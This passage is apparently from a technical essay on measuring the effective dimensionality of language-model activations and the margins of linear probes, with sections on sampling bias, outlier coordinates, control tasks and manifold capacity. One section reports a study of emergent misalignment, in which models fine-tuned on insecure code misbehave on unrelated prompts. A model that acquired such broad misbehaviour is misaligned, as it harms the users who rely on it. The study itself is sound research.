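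In their toy model, Guo and colleagues use a different participation ratio that does count features. It applies the same kind of formula to the lengths of the feature vectors instead of the eigenvalues. If 800 features have vectors of equal length and the rest have vectors of length zero, the result is 800, whatever the width. A value above the width implies superposition. But in a trained model, researchers would first have to estimate the feature vectors, for example with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

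### All activations, centroids and the spread within one identity

So far the calculation has treated the activations as one undivided set. If each activation comes from a text about a known item, there are at least three things whose dimensionality one could measure:

- all the activations together;
- the centroids, one for each item;
- the spread of the activations for a single item, such as "teapot", around their centroid.

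If each item has the same number of texts, the covariance of all the activations equals the covariance of the item centroids plus the average covariance within an item. The three PRs don't add this way, because PR is not a linear function of the eigenvalues. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports all three PRs separately for groups of text embeddings, which seems like good practice.

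An example with 100 items, in ten categories of ten, shows how much the choice matters. Context accounts for 85% of the variance, spread evenly over 400 dimensions. Differences between categories account for 10%, over 9 dimensions, and differences between items in the same category account for 5%, over another 90. All these dimensions are perpendicular. The table gives the PR of three sets of vectors as the individual components get shorter.

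| Individual components | All activations | Centroids | Centroids minus their category's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full length | 340 | 20 | 90 |
| Half length | 317 | 11 | 90 |
| Absent | 309 | 9 | nothing left to measure |

If the activations lose every distinction between individual items, the participation ratio of all the activations falls by only 9%, because most of the variance comes from context. A researcher who measured only this ratio could easily miss the loss.

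The conjecture is about telling items apart, so it concerns the centroids. These differ from one another along 99 dimensions, but their PR is only 20 because they mostly reflect the categories. Subtracting each category's mean leaves the components that carry identity, which have a PR of 90. That PR would be the same if these components were half as large, because PR ignores overall scale. PR can therefore show whether the differences between items are spread over many directions, but whether they are large enough to read has to be measured separately. The spread within each item is noise that a probe has to overcome, and its effect on separability also depends on the margin.

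Centroids are also estimates. With ten texts per item, each centroid in the example keeps a tenth of the context variance, which is 8.5% of the total variance, compared with 15% for the real differences between centroids. Since context varies in many directions, this error tends to raise the centroids' PR. Comparing two models' PRs is therefore unfair if one model's centroids average more texts than the other's. The neuroscience study *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation*, which averages neural recordings over repeated trials for each of eight targets, handles a similar problem by subsampling so that both experimental conditions have the same number of trials.

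### A thousand personas

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, measured something close to centroid dimensionality. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained further on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, to misbehave on unrelated prompts. Costa and Vicente suspected that this training also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. They gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 short persona descriptions and told it to role-play each one. After each of the model's 94 layers, they recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt and computed the PR of the 1,000 centred vectors, which had 4096 dimensions.

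At the final layer, a version of the model trained on insecure code had a participation ratio (PR) 10.5% below the original's. A version trained on secure code had a drop about a third as large, which leaves about 7 percentage points attributable to the insecure code. The effect was small and uneven in most other layers. Averaged over all 94 layers, the insecure version's change in PR was only about half a percentage point lower than the secure version's.

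Costa and Vicente rightly point out that the drop can't be explained by the whole set of personas moving together in a "dark" direction, because PR ignores shifts and uniform rescaling. But for the same reason, the drop doesn't establish that personas moved closer together. PR would also have dropped if the differences between personas had grown along one direction and stayed the same along every other.

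Each persona's vector also came from a single prompt, so these are centroids only in a loose sense. Averaging over many prompts would separate the persona from the wording of its description. There was only one training run for each kind of code, so the intervals Costa and Vicente report cover variation among subsets of personas but not among training runs.

### Too few samples

PR is biased downwards when there are few activations. If they have roughly equal lengths after centring, the work of Chun and colleagues implies that

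$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of activations. Their full formula has another term for experiments that record only some of the neurons, but in a language model one can record every coordinate.

Suppose two layers vary equally in every direction, so that their true PRs equal their widths of 512 and 4096. With 200 activations from each, the measured PRs are about 144 and 191. The true PRs differ by a factor of eight, but the wide layer's measured PR is only about a third larger. The measured values are 28% and 5% of the widths, so the wide layer appears to leave most of its dimensions unused, although both layers use all of theirs. Getting within 10% of the true value takes about nine times as many activations as the true PR, or roughly 37,000 for the wide layer. Activations from neighbouring tokens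 in the same text are not independent, so they are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

Every model needs the same number of samples, but the comparison in this example meets that condition and is still wrong. One can check for this problem by repeating the measurement on subsets of different sizes. For the wide layer, 200, 400 and 800 activations would give estimates of about 191, 364 and 669. The estimate nearly doubles each time, a clear sign that it depends more on the sample size than on the layer. One can also plot $1/\mathrm{PR}$ against $1/n$ and extend the line to $1/n = 0$.

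Chun and colleagues remove most of the bias by leaving out the terms that pair an activation with itself. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the average squared inner product over all pairs of centred activations, including these self-pairs. The self-pairs add the $1/n$ because an activation's inner product with itself is much larger than its inner product with others. The corrected estimator also adjusts for the centring.

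On synthetic data with a true dimensionality of 50, the estimator gave about 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. Chun and colleagues also tested it on a Llama 3 model with a width of 4096, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The corrected estimate hardly changed as they removed sentences. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary PR was far too low, but it still rose and fell across layers in roughly the right pattern. The persona comparison is similarly stable because all three versions of the model have the same width and received the same prompts. If anything, the downward bias would have made the drop look smaller than it was.

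An extension of the estimator handles noisy data but needs two independent measurements of each item. For centroids, these could come from two separate batches of texts about the same objects, such as teapots and saucepans. Errors specific to one batch then cancel on average when measurements are multiplied across batches.

A null model shows what pure noise would look like. In random-matrix theory, 200 samples of equal noise in 512 dimensions produce eigenvalues up to about 6.8 times the true variance, so a few large eigenvalues in a small sample may be due to noise alone. *EigenTrack* (2025) uses this kind of null to find eigenvalues of language-model activations that fall outside the range expected from noise. Shuffling the data provides another null. *Predictions enable top-down pattern separation in the macaque face-processing hierarchy* tests whether the PR of brain responses is lower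 than the values from 1,000 random permutations. For identity, one could shuffle the item labels before averaging, which gives the PR of "centroids" that contain no identity information.

### A few very large coordinates

Many language models have a few coordinates with far more variance than the rest. If one coordinate carries a share $s$ of the variance, and the others are uncorrelated and share the remainder equally, then

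$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{s^2 + (1-s)^2/(m-1)}$$

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest coordinate carried about 9% of the variance on average and described this concentration as moderate. But a 9% share is enough to lower the PR from 512 to 103 in a layer of width 512 and from 4096 to 120 in a layer of width 4096, which removes nearly all of the difference between the two layers.

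Some models are much more extreme. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach values of around 8,000, and in models of this kind one or two components explain 50% to 90% of the variance in the affected layers. Activations in Llama-3-8B reach only 30 to 40, and models like it need hundreds of components to explain the same share. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* describes a healthy model of width 1,024 in which one direction carried 99.5% of the variance at an intermediate layer, giving an effective rank of 1.06 when computed from eigenvalues. The model worked normally, so it hadn't lost nearly all of its information.

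One correction is to divide each activation by the root mean square of its coordinates. This gives all activations the same length, so a few very large ones can no longer dominate. In the model just mentioned, it raised the effective rank from 1.06 to 309. Many language models apply a similar normalisation to the input to each layer, which helps justify the correction. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* instead clips the five most variable coordinates at three standard deviations from their means. This removes rare spikes but barely changes a coordinate that is highly variable on every input.

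Standardising is more drastic. It divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates have the same variance. A formula in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* shows which part of the PR this changes. In simpler notation, it is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{m}{1 + U + (m-1)\,Q}$$

Here $U$ measures how unequal the coordinates' variances are. It is the squared standard deviation of those variances divided by their squared mean. $Q$ is the average squared covariance between two different coordinates, divided by the same squared mean. Standardising the coordinates sets $U$ to zero and turns the covariances in $Q$ into correlations. If one of 512 uncorrelated coordinates carries half of the total variance, standardising raises the PR from about 4 to 512.

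But standardising works only when the dominant direction lines up with a coordinate axis. If half the variance lies along the diagonal direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and the rest is spread evenly, every coordinate already has the same variance, so standardising has no effect and the PR stays at about 4. Since the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, it is hard to argue that one of these layers really has 128 times as many dimensions as the other. Standardising also gives nearly constant coordinates as much weight as any other, which may amplify noise.

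PR has a more basic problem as a measure of what a model can represent. Rescaling individual coordinates can move the PR almost anywhere between 1 and $m$ without changing what a linear probe can read, provided that the probe's training doesn't penalise large weights. If a coordinate shrinks to a tenth, the probe can multiply the corresponding weight by 10. A layer with a PR of 4 may therefore allow exactly the same distinctions between teapots and saucepans as a layer with a PR of 512.

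## Probe margins: how they are computed and compared across widths

Rescaling coordinates can change a layer's PR without changing what a linear probe can decode, so it makes sense to measure the probe's performance directly. A probe margin shows whether an activation is classified correctly and how far it is from being misclassified. Margins can therefore distinguish between probes that both reach 100% accuracy.

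### Scores, distances and spreads

Suppose a linear probe separates teapots from saucepans with a weight vector $v$ and a constant $b$. Let $y$ be $+1$ for teapots and $-1$ for saucepans. For an activation $h$, people use the word "margin" for at least three quantities:

- The raw score is $y(v^\top h + b)$, which is positive if the probe is right.
- The geometric margin is the raw score divided by the length of the weight vector, $\lVert v \rVert$. It is the signed distance from $h$ to the boundary.
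- The normalised margin is the geometric margin divided by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of activations of the same class along the direction of $v$.

For example, let $v = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$, and suppose a teapot activation is at $(3, 4)$. The raw score is $9 + 16 - 5 = 20$, and the distance from the boundary is $20/5 = 4$. If teapot activations have a standard deviation of 2 in this direction, the normalised margin is $4/2 = 2$. Doubling $v$ and $b$ would double the raw score but leave the boundary, the distance and the normalised margin unchanged.

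If the activations of a class are Gaussian along $v$, the average normalised margin determines the error rate. An average of 2 gives an error rate of 2.3%. The distances calculated earlier for interference, 0.7 noise units for teapots and 1.9 for saucepans, are average normalised margins for an ideal probe.

The terminology varies. *Is margin preserved after random projection?* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2012) uses "normalised margin" for the score divided by the lengths of both $v$ and $h$, which is a cosine. This also removes the overall scale, but a large mean shared by all activations makes every $h$ longer and so lowers the cosine, without bringing teapots any closer to saucepans.

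### Which boundary the probe learns

When some flat boundary separates the training activations perfectly, infinitely many others do too. A hard-margin classifier chooses the one whose nearest training activation is as far away as possible. It solves

$$\min_{v,\,b} \lVert v \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(v^\top h_i + b) \geq 1 \text{ for every } i$$

The nearest activations then have a raw score of exactly 1 and lie $1/\lVert v \rVert$ from the boundary, so smaller weights give a wider margin. Only these activations determine the boundary, so one mislabelled text can move it a long way or leave the problem without a solution.

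A regularised classifier allows some errors in exchange for smaller weights. Regularised logistic regression, the most common probe, minimises

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\left(1 + e^{-y_i(v^\top h_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Here every activation has some influence on the boundary.

Without the penalty, logistic regression has no solution on separable data, because doubling the weights of a perfect probe always lowers the loss. The weights therefore keep growing during training. For large scores, each activation's loss is about $e^{-\text{score}}$, so as the weights grow, the activations nearest the boundary contribute most of the loss. For example, an activation at distance 1 contributes about 150 times as much loss as one at distance 2 when $\lVert v \rVert = 5$, and about 22,000 times as much when $\lVert v \rVert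 = 10$. Training therefore turns the boundary away from the nearest activations, as a hard-margin classifier does. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that gradient descent converges to the hard-margin direction from any starting point.

This convergence is very slow. After $t$ steps, the loss shrinks like $1/t$, but the gap between the current margin and the largest possible one shrinks only like $1/\log t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million roughly halves the gap. Two probes trained on the same activations can therefore have different margins only because one trained for longer. Soudry and colleagues also found that the Adam optimiser converged to a different direction in their example. If the constant $b$ is treated as one more weight, as is common, the probe converges to a slightly different boundary, because $b^2$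 then counts towards the length being minimised.

A very small explicit penalty avoids the dependence on training time, since the solution approaches the hard-margin one as $\lambda$ goes to zero. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) sets out this equivalence for separable data. With a larger penalty, the probe generally doesn't maximise the margin, though it may do better on new texts.

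### Many identities

With 100 items, one option is to train a separate probe for each pair, which takes 4,950 probes. This gives the best chance of separating each pair, but it assumes that someone has already narrowed the possibilities to two.

The alternative is to learn one weight vector $v_i$ and one constant $b_i$ per item and choose the item with the highest score. For an activation whose true item is $i$, the margin is then

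$$\min_{j \neq i} \frac{(v_i - v_j)^\top h + b_i - b_j}{\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert}$$

If the probe is right, the margin is the distance to the nearest point where its answer would change. The item whose boundary is nearest isn't always the one with the second-highest score, because each score gap is divided by its own $\|v_i - v_j\|$. To normalise the margin, one divides each term by the spread of item $i$'s activations along $v_i - v_j$ before taking the minimum.

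Adding rivals can lower the minimum but not raise it, so two models should be compared on the same set of items. The result about gradient descent also holds here. Soudry and colleagues show that, for nearly all separable datasets, gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights for which the true item outscores every rival by at least 1.

### Two probes with perfect accuracy

Suppose probes on two models both classify 200 held-out texts correctly. The last column shows the result of multiplying all of Model A's activations by 10 and retraining the probe with a suitably adjusted penalty.

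| | Model A | Model B | Model A, times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average distance from the boundary | 1.5 | 3 | 15 |
| Spread within a class along the probe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Average normalised margin | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Before the rescaling, the two models differ more than their accuracy suggests. If the spread is Gaussian, the probe on Model A misclassifies about one text in 740, so a test with 200 texts would show no errors about three quarters of the time. If the spread doubled in both models, the probe would misclassify 7% of texts on Model A and only 0.1% on Model B. A margin can therefore reveal a loss of identity information before accuracy falls. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the same idea in learning theory, where margin-based bounds imply that predictors with a large margin on the training data generalise well.

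After the rescaling, Model A's activations are five times as far from the boundary as Model B's, but teapots are no easier to detect. The geometric margin is therefore useful for comparing models only if their activations have similar scales. They often don't. For example, activation sizes in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B are very different. Raw scores are even less useful for comparing models, because hard-margin training gives the nearest training activation a score of 1 in every model.

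The normalised margin is still 3. It would also stay the same if each coordinate were rescaled separately, as long as the probe's weights changed to match. But training may not produce those weights, because both the hard-margin criterion and the penalty depend on the scale of each coordinate. Very large normalised margins also shouldn't be converted into error rates, because 200 texts are too few to check whether the distribution is still Gaussian six standard deviations out.

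### Wide layers can separate anything

A probe on a layer of width $m$ has $m + 1$ adjustable numbers, the weights and the constant. Given $m + 1$ or fewer training activations in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane and so on), one can solve the equations

$$v^\top h_i + b = y_i$$

for all of them at once, whatever the labels are. So 200 items with one activation each can be split in any way at all in a layer of width 512, and a perfect training score means nothing. The solution also gives every training activation in a class exactly the same score. The spread along the probe is then zero, and the normalised margin on the training data is infinite.

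Cover's theorem extends this to larger numbers of activations. In the version that Kuchelmeister (2024), in *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes*, attributes to several people working independently in the early 1960s, the fraction of all labellings of $n$ points that a probe with a constant can separate is

$$\frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{j=0}^{m} \binom{n-1}{j}$$

For 200 points, the fraction of labellings a probe can separate is less than one in a million at a width of 64, exactly one half at a width of 99, and 1 at any width from 199 up. This abrupt change creates a confound for the conjecture about small models. With 2,000 activations, a probe can separate every labelling at a width of 4096 and almost none at a width of 512, so the wider model would appear to hold more information even if the labels were random. Kuchelmeister points out that class imbalance also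 makes separation easier, which matters for probes that compare one item with all the others.

Real activations may not be in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's theorem to data with low-dimensional structure. Cover's separation capacity, the number of points beyond which most labellings become inseparable, is twice the width. In the extended version, it is twice the number of linear dimensions the data span, or twice the smallest number spanned by any one component if the data have several. If activations in a layer of width 4096 lay exactly in a 50-dimensional subspace, the capacity would be about 100 points instead of 8,192. But even a tiny amount of variance in the other directions restores the full span, so a low PR doesn't remove the confound.

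Margins on training data have the same problem in a milder form. If 200 activations are random vectors of length about 1 with random labels, the largest achievable margin is about 0.056 at a width of 512 and 0.069 at a width of 4096. The wider layer's margin is 23% larger, even though the activations carry no information about the labels at either width. On new random vectors, the average margin would be zero at both widths.

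### Held-out texts and equal training

Margins should therefore be computed on texts the probe was not trained on. For object identity, these texts should describe the same objects in new contexts and new words. If the test set contains a paraphrase of a training sentence, the probe may classify it by its similarity to that sentence rather than by the object it describes, so all paraphrases of a description should go on the same side of the train/test split.

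Held-out margins can still be low because the probe had too few examples. In the interference example, the margin of 1.9 at a width of 4096 assumes an ideal probe. A simple probe estimates its direction from the texts by taking the difference between the mean teapot and mean saucepan activations. With 100 texts per item, the estimate has a cosine of 0.39 with the ideal direction, so the margin falls to 0.75 and the error rate rises from 3% to 23%. With 1,000 texts per item, the margin is about 1.5.

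Both models need the same number of labelled texts, but that may not be enough for a fair comparison. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) gives a law in which a probe's progress towards its best achievable performance depends on the number of labels times the square root of the number of model parameters. A model with 100 times as many parameters would need only a tenth as many labels to make the same progress, so with equal numbers of labels, the smaller model's probe is further from its best performance. Training probes on several sample sizes shows whether the gap between the models closes as labels are added.

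Two models' probes are regularised equally if the same procedure is used to choose $\lambda$ for each, even if the resulting values differ. If one model's activations are 10 times larger, weights a tenth as large produce the same scores, and the penalty on them is 100 times smaller. A sensible procedure is to subtract the mean, rescale each model's activations to have a mean squared length of 1, and choose $\lambda$ from the same list for both models using a separate validation set. Validation error is a safer guide than validation loss. In an image classifier that Soudry and colleagues trained without regularisation, the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9% between epochs 50 and 4000, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the growing weights increased the loss on each remaining mistake.

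### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe trained on random labels should perform at chance on held-out data. *To See or To Please* (2026) ran this check on three models that process both images and text, using 1,000 samples. Average accuracy was between 0.478 and 0.486, and no layer of any model exceeded 0.53. Probes trained on the real labels, which marked whether the input included the image, reached at least 0.99 on the same layers.

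Shuffling labels only within groups is a stricter control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when patched into another run. States from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled labels among states at the same position and kept the penalty chosen for the real probe. The real probes all beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For identity probes, the equivalent control is to shuffle the labels "teapot" and "saucepan" among texts about kitchen vessels.

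Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a different kind of randomness. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can solve this task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

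| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The linear probe was almost as accurate as the neural network and much less able to memorise. Accuracy was 0.6 points higher on the first layer than on the second, but the second had higher selectivity, probably because words are easier to recognise in the first. The difference in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

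Control tasks need some adaptation for teapots. For a category probe, the control is to assign each item to a random category, such as teapots to weather and thunderstorms to vessels. A probe then has to tell the items apart to succeed, so the control measures the identity information that the conjecture is about. High control accuracy is a reason to doubt the category probe, but it may also mean that the model encodes this identity information well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection, that the method assumes the representation doesn't encode the control task. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a random part-of-speech task and so looked unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

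The same control is useless for an identity probe, because giving every item a random name only renames the classes. An alternative is to give each description a random label that its paraphrases share. If the probe predicts these labels on held-out paraphrases, it can recognise individual descriptions, and splitting paraphrases of one description between the training and test sets would inflate its score.

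Neither kind of shuffling rules out superficial differences between the texts. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on a benchmark, and it therefore also requires a comparison with the strongest classifier based on surface features. Descriptions of teapots tend to contain the word "tea", so a classifier that only counts words may do well. The test texts should include descriptions that this classifier gets wrong.

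### Projecting both models to the same width

Another way to handle the width confound is to multiply each model's activations by a random matrix that reduces them to a common number of dimensions, say 256. Shi, Shen and colleagues show that this can destroy a geometric margin. They place one class at $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ and the other at $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The margin is 1, and half of all projections onto a line separate the classes. Moving the points out to $-10$ and $10$ horizontally leaves the margin at 1, but then only about 6% of projections separate the classes.

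The cosine margin reflects this change, falling from 0.71 to 0.10, and a random projection does preserve it approximately. If the cosine margin of $N$ activations is $\gamma$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ a projection to $m'$ dimensions leaves a margin of at least $\gamma - 2\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, provided that

$$m' > \frac{12}{3\epsilon^2 - 2\epsilon^3} \ln\frac{6N}{\delta}$$

This condition doesn't depend on the original width. For 200 activations and a cosine margin of 0.5, it guarantees with 99% probability that the classes stay separable above about 1,350 dimensions. That is wider than many small models, and a smaller margin requires far more dimensions. But Shi, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative, so a projection to far fewer dimensions may still work.

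The effect of a random projection from $m$ to $m'$ dimensions on the normalised margin depends on how many dimensions the activations span. If they lie in a subspace of at most $m'$ dimensions, the projection loses no information that a suitably adjusted probe could use. If there is noise in every direction, the projection concentrates the same total noise in fewer dimensions, and the best normalised margin shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{m'/m}$. Projecting from 4096 dimensions to 512 would reduce it from 1.9 to 0.7, which is also the value calculated for a layer originally 512 wide.

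Projection adds the same interference that, according to the conjecture, causes the small model's difficulties, so it is not a neutral correction. It can help check whether the wide model keeps an advantage without its additional dimensions, but the unprojected held-out margins should appear alongside the projected ones. Keeping the directions with the most variance is no safer, because the differences between items may lie in directions with little variance.

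### Category and identity are correlated

An item's identity determines its category, so probes for the two can easily measure the same thing. A category probe may label teapots, saucepans and colanders as vessels by detecting each item separately. Testing it on new sentences about the same items wouldn't reveal this, so the test has to use items absent from training, such as a ladle.

The reverse problem is more serious for the conjecture. Suppose a probe has to identify one of 100 items, divided into ten categories of ten. A probe that detects only the category can pick a member at random and be right 10% of the time, which is ten times chance. It can also perfectly distinguish items from different categories, such as teapots and thunderstorms. Identity therefore has to be tested between similar items within a category, such as teapots and saucepans, which leaves 450 of the 4,950 pairs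 in this example.

Another option is to remove the confounding information before probing. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model* (2026) examined probes for the type of reasoning a problem requires, using problems from three datasets. It fitted a regression that predicted activations from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length, and then probed the residuals. Chance performance on the residuals would suggest that the original probe relied on format. But if each type of reasoning came from only one dataset, the regression would also remove any real difference between the types. Removing identity before testing a category probe has the same limit, because subtracting each item's mean also removes the category.

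Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the usual direction of probing with an encoding probe, which uses ridge regression to predict activations from labels and other interpretable features. They measure the share of the activations' variance that remains unexplained on test data, then remove one set of features at a time. The increase in unexplained variance measures what that set contributes beyond the remaining features.

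In the language model BERT and two versions of the speech model wav2vec2, removing word information did more damage than removing syntax. Removing syntax also did some damage, so the syntactic information was not just a by-product of recognising words. The encoding probe can also give very different results from an ordinary one. In the top layers of a wav2vec2 model trained to identify speakers, an ordinary probe still classified speech sounds better than a simple baseline, although phonetic features contributed almost nothing to the activations' variance.

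In the earlier example of 100 items, categories account for 10% of the variance and individual items for another 5%, so category labels alone would leave 90% unexplained and adding item labels would leave 85%. The 5-point difference measures the size of the individual components, but not whether a probe can read them, which depends on how much context varies in the same directions. The encoding probe and the margin are therefore complementary. A small margin with an unchanged variance share suggests more noise along the probe, whereas weaker individual components would be expected to reduce both. Shen and colleagues caution that a feature set's measured contribution depends on its size and richness, so two models should receive identical labels.

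### A recipe

To compare the identity margins of two models, one can proceed as follows:

1. Choose categories with several similar items, and write many descriptions of each item that don't name it. Use the same texts for both models.
2. Split the descriptions into training, validation and test sets, keeping paraphrases together.
3. Record activations at comparable layers and token positions. Subtract the training mean and rescale to a mean squared length of 1.
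4. For each pair of items in the same category, train a logistic regression with equal numbers of texts per item. Choose the penalty on the validation set.
5. On the test set, compute each text's signed distance from the boundary and divide it by the spread of test activations for that item along the probe.
6. Repeat with shuffled labels, with a classifier based on surface features, and with half and a quarter of the training texts. If width is a concern, also repeat with several random projections to a common width.

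The spread in step 5 must be computed on held-out texts, because it can be close to zero on the training set. The spread and the distance are worth reporting separately, since a change in either could lower the normalised margin. The accuracy and the chosen penalty are also worth reporting.

An average margin can hide a few items that the model confuses completely, so it is more informative to report the distribution, including the median, the lower percentiles and the share of texts below zero. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the distribution of a different margin, the distance from a hidden state to the boundary between two next-token predictions. GPT-2 XL had a slightly lower median than other models but the widest interquartile range, which an average alone would not show.

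The uncertainty should reflect the number of items, not the number of texts. Suppose there are 100 items with 50 texts each, and the items' average normalised margins have a standard deviation of 1. The margins for texts about one item also have a standard deviation of about 1, by construction. The standard error of the overall mean is 0.10, but treating the 5,000 texts as independent would give 0.02 and make the interval five times too narrow. Pairs aren't independent either, because each item appears in several of them. A simple solution is to resample whole items within each category, recompute the margins for the pairs among them, and calculate the interval from the results.

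## How dimensionality and margin together determine separability

Activations from texts about teapots form a cloud around their centroid, and activations from texts about saucepans form another. How well a probe can separate the two clouds depends on where their centroids are and how the clouds spread out. Effective dimensionality describes part of that spread, so it isn't independent of the margin.

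### A margin in four parts

Suppose the teapot and saucepan clouds have the same shape. Their radius $R$ is the root-mean-square distance of activations from their centre, so $R^2$ is a cloud's total variance. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the two centres divided by $R$, and $s$ the share of a cloud's variance that lies along the line joining them. The standard deviation along that line is $R\sqrt{s}$. A probe pointing along it therefore has an average normalised margin (distance to the boundary divided by spread) of

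$$\frac{\Delta}{2\sqrt{s}} = \frac{\Delta}{2}\sqrt{\frac{D}{q}}, \qquad q = sD$$

where $D$ is the participation ratio (PR) of one cloud. A cloud spread evenly over $D$ directions has a share of $1/D$ along each, and $q$ compares the actual share along the line with that even share. The margin shrinks if the centres move together, the radius grows, the dimension falls or the spread turns towards the line.

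*Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) describes distance, dimension and overlap as independent mechanisms. They are separate terms, but a high dimension limits the overlap. $1/D$ is the sum of the squared variance shares along the cloud's axes, so no share can exceed $1/\sqrt{D}$. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) gives a tighter limit of $1/D$, but only for evenly spread clouds. If the line runs at a random angle to the cloud, $s$ averages $1/m$ whatever the dimension. $D$ then cancels out, so the cloud's PR does not affect this margin.

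### How many clouds fit in a layer

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, studied a harder task than separating one pair. Give each of $P$ items a random label, plus or minus. A flat boundary through the origin must then put every point of every cloud on the side that matches its item's label. In a wide layer, this almost always works up to a certain number of clouds and almost never works beyond it. The manifold capacity $\alpha$ is that number divided by the width. ("Manifold" here means a cloud of activations.)

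If each cloud is a single point, the capacity is 2, as in Cover's theorem. At the other extreme, where each cloud extends without limit along $D$ directions, the probe's weight vector has to be perpendicular to all $PD$ directions, which leaves $m - PD$ dimensions for separating the centres. Setting $P = 2(m - PD)$ gives a capacity of $2/(1 + 2D)$, or about 0.1 for ten-dimensional clouds.

Real clouds lie in between. When $D$ is above about 5, Chung and colleagues' result works out to

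$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \approx (1 + t^2)\,\Phi(t) + t\,\varphi(t), \qquad t = \frac{R\sqrt{D}}{\sqrt{1 + R^2}}$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard Gaussian. In this formula, $R$ is relative to the centre's distance from the origin.

| Radius | Dimension | Capacity | Clouds at a width of 4096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (single points) | none | 2 | 8,192 |
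| 0.1 | 10 | 1.24 | 5,100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.52 | 2,100 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.53 | 2,200 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.21 | 850 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.02 | 80 |

Separability depends mostly on the product $R\sqrt{D}$. A boundary that has to suit thousands of other clouds points in an essentially random direction relative to any one cloud. If its weight vector has a component of about 1 along each axis, its total component within the cloud's $D$ directions is about $\sqrt{D}$. The cloud's nearest point to the wrong side is then $R\sqrt{D}$ closer to it than the centre is. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) describes the resulting trade-off, in which capacity stays the same as long as $R\sqrt{D}$ does. The third and fourth rows of the table are an example.

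The radius and dimension in this theory describe the anchor points, which are the points the boundary presses against, rather than the whole cloud. For small ellipsoids the dimension equals the ordinary PR, but for larger ones it can be much higher. Chung and colleagues give the example of a cloud with 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. Its dimension is about 14 when the cloud is small, but approaches 200 as the cloud grows and the short axes matter more. Using the teapot cloud's PR in the formula can therefore overstate the capacity.

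Li and colleagues turn the same theory into a formula for the margin. When $R\sqrt{D}$ is well above 1 and a layer holds $P = \alpha m$ clouds, the largest margin that every point can have is about

$$\kappa \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 + R^2}{\alpha}} - R\sqrt{D}$$

in units of the centres' distance from the origin divided by $\sqrt{m}$. With 41 clouds of radius 1 at a width of 4096, halving the dimension from 100 to 50 raises the margin from 4.1 to 7.1. This is the margin of the most exposed points, so it isn't comparable with an average over texts.

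One can also estimate capacity by simulation. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes projecting the clouds onto random subspaces and finding the smallest one in which a boundary can still separate them. The capacity is the number of clouds divided by the dimension of that subspace.

### Learning from a few examples

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, analysed a classifier that averages $n$ activations for each of two items and assigns every new activation to the nearer average. Its error rate on new teapots is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds the signal-to-noise ratio

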